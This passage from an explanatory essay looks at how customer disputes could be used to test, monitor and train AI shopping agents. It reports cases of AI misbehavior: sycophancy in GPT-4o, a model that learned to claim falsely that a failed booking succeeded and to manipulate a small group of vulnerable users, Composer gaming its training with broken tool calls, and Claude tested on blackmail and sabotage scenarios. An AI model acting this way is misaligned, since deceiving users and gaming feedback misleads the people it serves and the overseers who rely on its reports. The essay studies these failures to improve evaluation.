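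A weaker assumption lets the propensity vary, as long as it depends only on details in the record. If the researchers know the propensities, they can correct for them by counting each confirmed plan as 25 real ones and each confirmed laptop as about three. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that labeling a small random sample can provide an estimate of the class prior. When only 0.3% of purchases are true cases, though, the sample can't be very small, and estimating a separate propensity for each kind of mistake would take an even larger one.

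These corrections fail if reporting depends on something outside the record, such as whether the customer reads card statements. They also fail if a kind of misbehavior has no chance of being reported. If nobody ever notices that an agent steers customers towards certain shops, the classifier will learn to treat those purchases as normal.

### Finding new test scenarios

These problems matter least for finding new tests, because one confirmed case is enough to show that a failure can happen. Ning and colleagues expected harmful mistakes made without an attacker to be too sporadic to collect in large numbers, so they created some. They had an AI model choose from 13 kinds of risky goal, such as deleting a file, had an agent carry out the goal, and spliced the agent's actions into a normal run. They checked that the results were plausible, but this method can produce only failures that somebody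 has already imagined. Dai and colleagues argue that individual reports are valuable because they reveal "unknown unknowns".

To turn the wrong-filter case into a test, a developer would recreate the request, the shop and the customer's permissions, with the right part out of stock. The developer would then run the agent many times with different products to see whether it substitutes parts that don't fit.

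A set of such tests would be a poor guide to how often an agent misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared two ways of predicting whether a new model would produce more or less of various kinds of banned content. One used prompts that had caused failures before, which is roughly what a collection of disputes would be. The other replayed a random sample of recent conversations with the new model. For content whose frequency changed by at least half, the first method predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time and the second 92%. Developers should therefore use disputes to decide what to test for, and a random sample of purchases to estimate how often each kind of misbehavior happens.

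Purchases would be harder to replay than conversations, because prices and stock change and the test mustn't place real orders. A similar mismatch between the replay and real use caused Williams and colleagues' worst error. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way for a model to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

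### Watching for changes after an update

Suppose an update doubles the number of purchases in which the agent exceeds its instructions, from 3,000 to 6,000 in a million. Total disputes would rise only from 5,585 to 6,170, or about 10%, an increase that a holiday sale could easily cause. The share of disputes that are true cases would rise from 10.7% to 19.4%. If the reviewers read 500 disputes from each version, they would find about 54 true cases before the update and 97 after it, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

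The developer could run the sequential tests that Dai and colleagues designed on these confirmed cases instead of on raw complaints. Reviewers shouldn't know which version made each purchase. The developer should also compare several weeks before and after the change, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more within one model's release than between successive models. They note that changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

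A fall in confirmed disputes could mean that the new version exceeds its instructions less often, or that it is better at convincing customers that nothing went wrong. Checking the random sample of undisputed purchases could show which explanation is right. This check would matter most if the provider had trained the new version on customers' reactions.

### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

The many complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025 followed a serious failure with this kind of training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score a model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means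 something went wrong. But users can also favor responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

OpenAI had a chance to catch this before release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, engineers tried several versions on some of ChatGPT's users. People preferred the one called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the team had only its impression to weigh against the favorable user results, and the company released HH.

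The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. (Dai and colleagues count about a week because they date the update slightly earlier.)

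Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

User feedback therefore helped cause the problem and then exposed it. A thumbs-up records only that one response pleased one person, and OpenAI had trained the model to earn more of them. Users described in their complaints what was wrong with the model, and people at OpenAI read them and decided to restore an earlier version. This suggests using complaints as an alarm rather than as a training signal. Even as an alarm they had limits, because the restored version was also too sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged.

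### Agents that learn to avoid complaints

A provider that trained its agent to minimize disputes would reward it for good purchases, but also for anything else that keeps customers from objecting. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed a similar problem in small language models trained on feedback from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded.

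The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying and began to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In a separate therapy-like task, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize those users and encouraged harmful behavior only in them, so tests on typical users would have missed the problem.

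These users were simulated, and the conversations ended before any of them could discover that they had no ticket. Real customers can file a dispute weeks later, so training on disputes would eventually punish that lie. It would still reward lies that customers never discover, such as blaming the shop for a protection plan that the agent added.

Something similar has happened with real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. At first, the training process discarded any example with a broken tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. It later learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Similarly, a shopping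 agent that loses points only for disputes could score well by buying nothing, or by making the customer confirm every detail.

Cursor fixed both problems, and Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the results. That is plausible for code, because users usually react to Composer's work within an hour. But a shopping agent might make thousands of purchases before the first dispute arrived.

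Training on praise can also distort a model's behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot to earn more heart reactions, which users gave to only about 0.1% of messages. The version with the strongest incentive received 28% more hearts, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The researchers also warn that pushing too hard for hearts produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

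### Would reviewed labels be safer?

The main reply to these examples is that the labels come from a reviewer, not directly from customer feedback. A reviewer who reads the log of the failed booking can see the error and mark the agent's claim of success as false, even if the customer was pleased. If the training data also includes a random sample of undisputed purchases, the agent can't avoid a bad label just by keeping the customer from complaining.

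Reviewing the logs works well for lies that they expose and less well for subtle steering. The AI model that filtered the booking conversations caught the lies but missed the steering, which looked like ordinary advice. Human reviewers with complete logs should do better, but training on their labels would still favor whatever misbehavior they tend to overlook.

An agent trained on good labels can also learn too narrow a lesson. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put Anthropic's Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers trained an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in very similar situations. Its misbehavior on the tests fell from 22% to 15%, or to about 3% when the examples also gave good reasons for the behavior. But training on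 cases like the test didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, improved the test results just as much and also improved the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues think these examples worked because they taught the model the principles behind good behavior.

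An agent trained on the 600 confirmed cases might therefore stop exceeding budgets, pass every test built from the same disputes, and still tell customers it had cancelled subscriptions when it hadn't. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, and misreading a spending limit may be one. Hiding a failure is more likely to reflect a broader problem.

A provider could check for this by training the agent on labels for some kinds of failure and testing it on others. For example, it might train on wrong items and exceeded budgets, and test on false reports and steering. If the agent improved only on the first group, the training would have fixed particular mistakes without making the agent more trustworthy. The provider should also review a new random sample of undisputed purchases after each round of training, because an agent that had learned to avoid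 complaints would otherwise look like one that had stopped making mistakes.
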